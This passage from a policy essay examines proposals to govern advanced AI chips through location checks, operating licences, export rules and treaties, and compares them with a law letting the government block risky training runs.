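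Congress's June 2026 amendment mentions neither subject. Commerce could still study any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, but it would not have to adopt one. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.) A mechanism that halts a chip when its licence expires would seem to fall under this clause.

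The clause means that Commerce doesn't have to require an off-switch, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers over exports. A future administration might argue that those powers allow it to make a licence check a condition of export, though this would go against the apparent purpose of the first clause.

Other parts of the amendment would make it a poor basis for a licensing scheme. It covers only products for data centres, and it doesn't apply to chips in the United States, where several leading AI companies are based. It doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, so companies could meet the requirement with software or firmware. If foreign chips without location checks became common enough, Commerce could waive the requirements altogether after giving Congress 30 days' notice and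 a detailed analysis.

**How a location check works.** In Foster's version, a trusted device inside the data centre sends each GPU a random challenge to sign. A reply within 10 microseconds shows that the GPU is within about a mile. At 10 microseconds per GPU, the device could check 100,000 GPUs in one second. Foster suggests that a locked-down iPhone, whose location can be confirmed by satellite, would be good enough.

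Checks from farther away are less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to show that it has moved to another building.

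CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assesses whether such checks are worth having. It compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that signal timing backed by physical inspections is the strongest practical combination. CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends starting with a flexible rule so that companies can test different methods, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

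CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. One limit is that a check can't force a chip to respond. If a smuggler disconnects 500 chips from the network, the authority learns that they have stopped responding and can send an inspector to their last known address, but the chips keep working in the meantime, wherever they are.

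Under a licence requirement, a chip that never contacted the authority would eventually stop working. Foster proposes that each chip check its licence when it starts up, with renewal every six months. A smuggled chip could then run for up to six months, or longer if its owner never switched it off. Petrie's usage meter avoids the problem of chips that are never switched off. Licensing would work well with location checks, because the authority could use them to decide which licences not to renew.

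In November 2026 Foster still wanted to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and planned to introduce a stricter bill to do so in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

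### What the chip industry says

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new", "untested" and possibly infeasible, Newsroom America reports. But Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster supports the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account is fairly weak evidence on its own.

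Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas cloud companies supports Foster's account. According to Stanciuc, more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already use the software, and its records feed into audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are in authorised places.

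Location checks have had some testing in the rollout to 100,000 GPUs, but that is only as many as Foster imagines in one large data centre, and customers who run Nvidia's software voluntarily are not trying to deceive it. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement to begin. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the software alone.

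Honest customers worry about delays. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an American server company with a base in Malaysia, which said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Richard Rudometkin, the company's vice president of global sales, feared that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This suggests that licences might also be acceptable if chips with stronger controls could go to more countries. In its June 2026 amendment, Congress asks Commerce to consider a similar arrangement for chips with security mechanisms.

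Rudometkin was also responding to new rules on remote access. In November 2026 Commerce began requiring an export licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, partly to stop buyers from getting round export controls by renting chips in other countries. Neither a location check nor a basic chip licence would catch such rentals, because the chip is where it should be and its owner has permission to run it, while the customer logs in from somewhere else. To stop such a customer, a licensing authority would have to require the cloud company to check its customers' identities, and refuse to renew the licence if it didn't.

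### Treaties built on licences

A treaty could close the gap that an American scheme leaves, by bringing American and Chinese chip makers under the same rules. The pause button in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has this aim, as does Aarne and Petrie's plan for governments to sign rules together. Belfield's proposed import ban would give countries a reason to join.

Foster's version starts with fewer countries. Six democracies that control essential steps in chip production would share the signing key, and any four could issue a licence, so the scheme would survive the loss of a member such as Taiwan in a war. Foster hopes this would give international AI safety conferences something concrete to negotiate, namely the conditions for a licence. The scheme seems easier to achieve than a treaty between the United States and China. But China would have no vote and a strong reason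 to build its own chips faster, and the scheme would cover less of the world's computing as China's chip production grew.

Even a treaty that included China would depend on knowing how many chips each side had. If a country with a million AI chips hid 2 per cent of them before the treaty took effect, it would have 20,000 unlicensed chips, more than the 16,000 that would run a million agents in the earlier example. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, because the records could later help verify a treaty. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep such records but not require it to.

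If licences take until the 2030s to cover most chips, a treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely at first on inspections and existing records. The treaty could still require new chips to include a licence check, so that its signatories could add licensing later.

### Blocking dangerous training by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes an approach that needs no new hardware. A law would make leading AI companies assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

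Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. That worry is reasonable for any rule the largest companies help write, and it would apply equally to a licensing authority they advised.

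A law of this kind could take effect years before licensed chips were common. The companies it covers have known offices and data centres, and executives whom a court can punish. The law could also prevent a dangerous model from being built, which is much better than trying to withdraw one after its weights have spread. The government would depend on companies to obey and on evaluators to notice violations, but a large American company would find it hard to hide a major training run from people working inside it.

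The law wouldn't reach a foreign developer, a smuggler or someone running a downloaded model at home. A chip licence could reach some smugglers and foreign operators, and this is where it would add most to ordinary regulation. But they also have the most reason to look for older chips, Chinese chips and open models, which a licence wouldn't cover.
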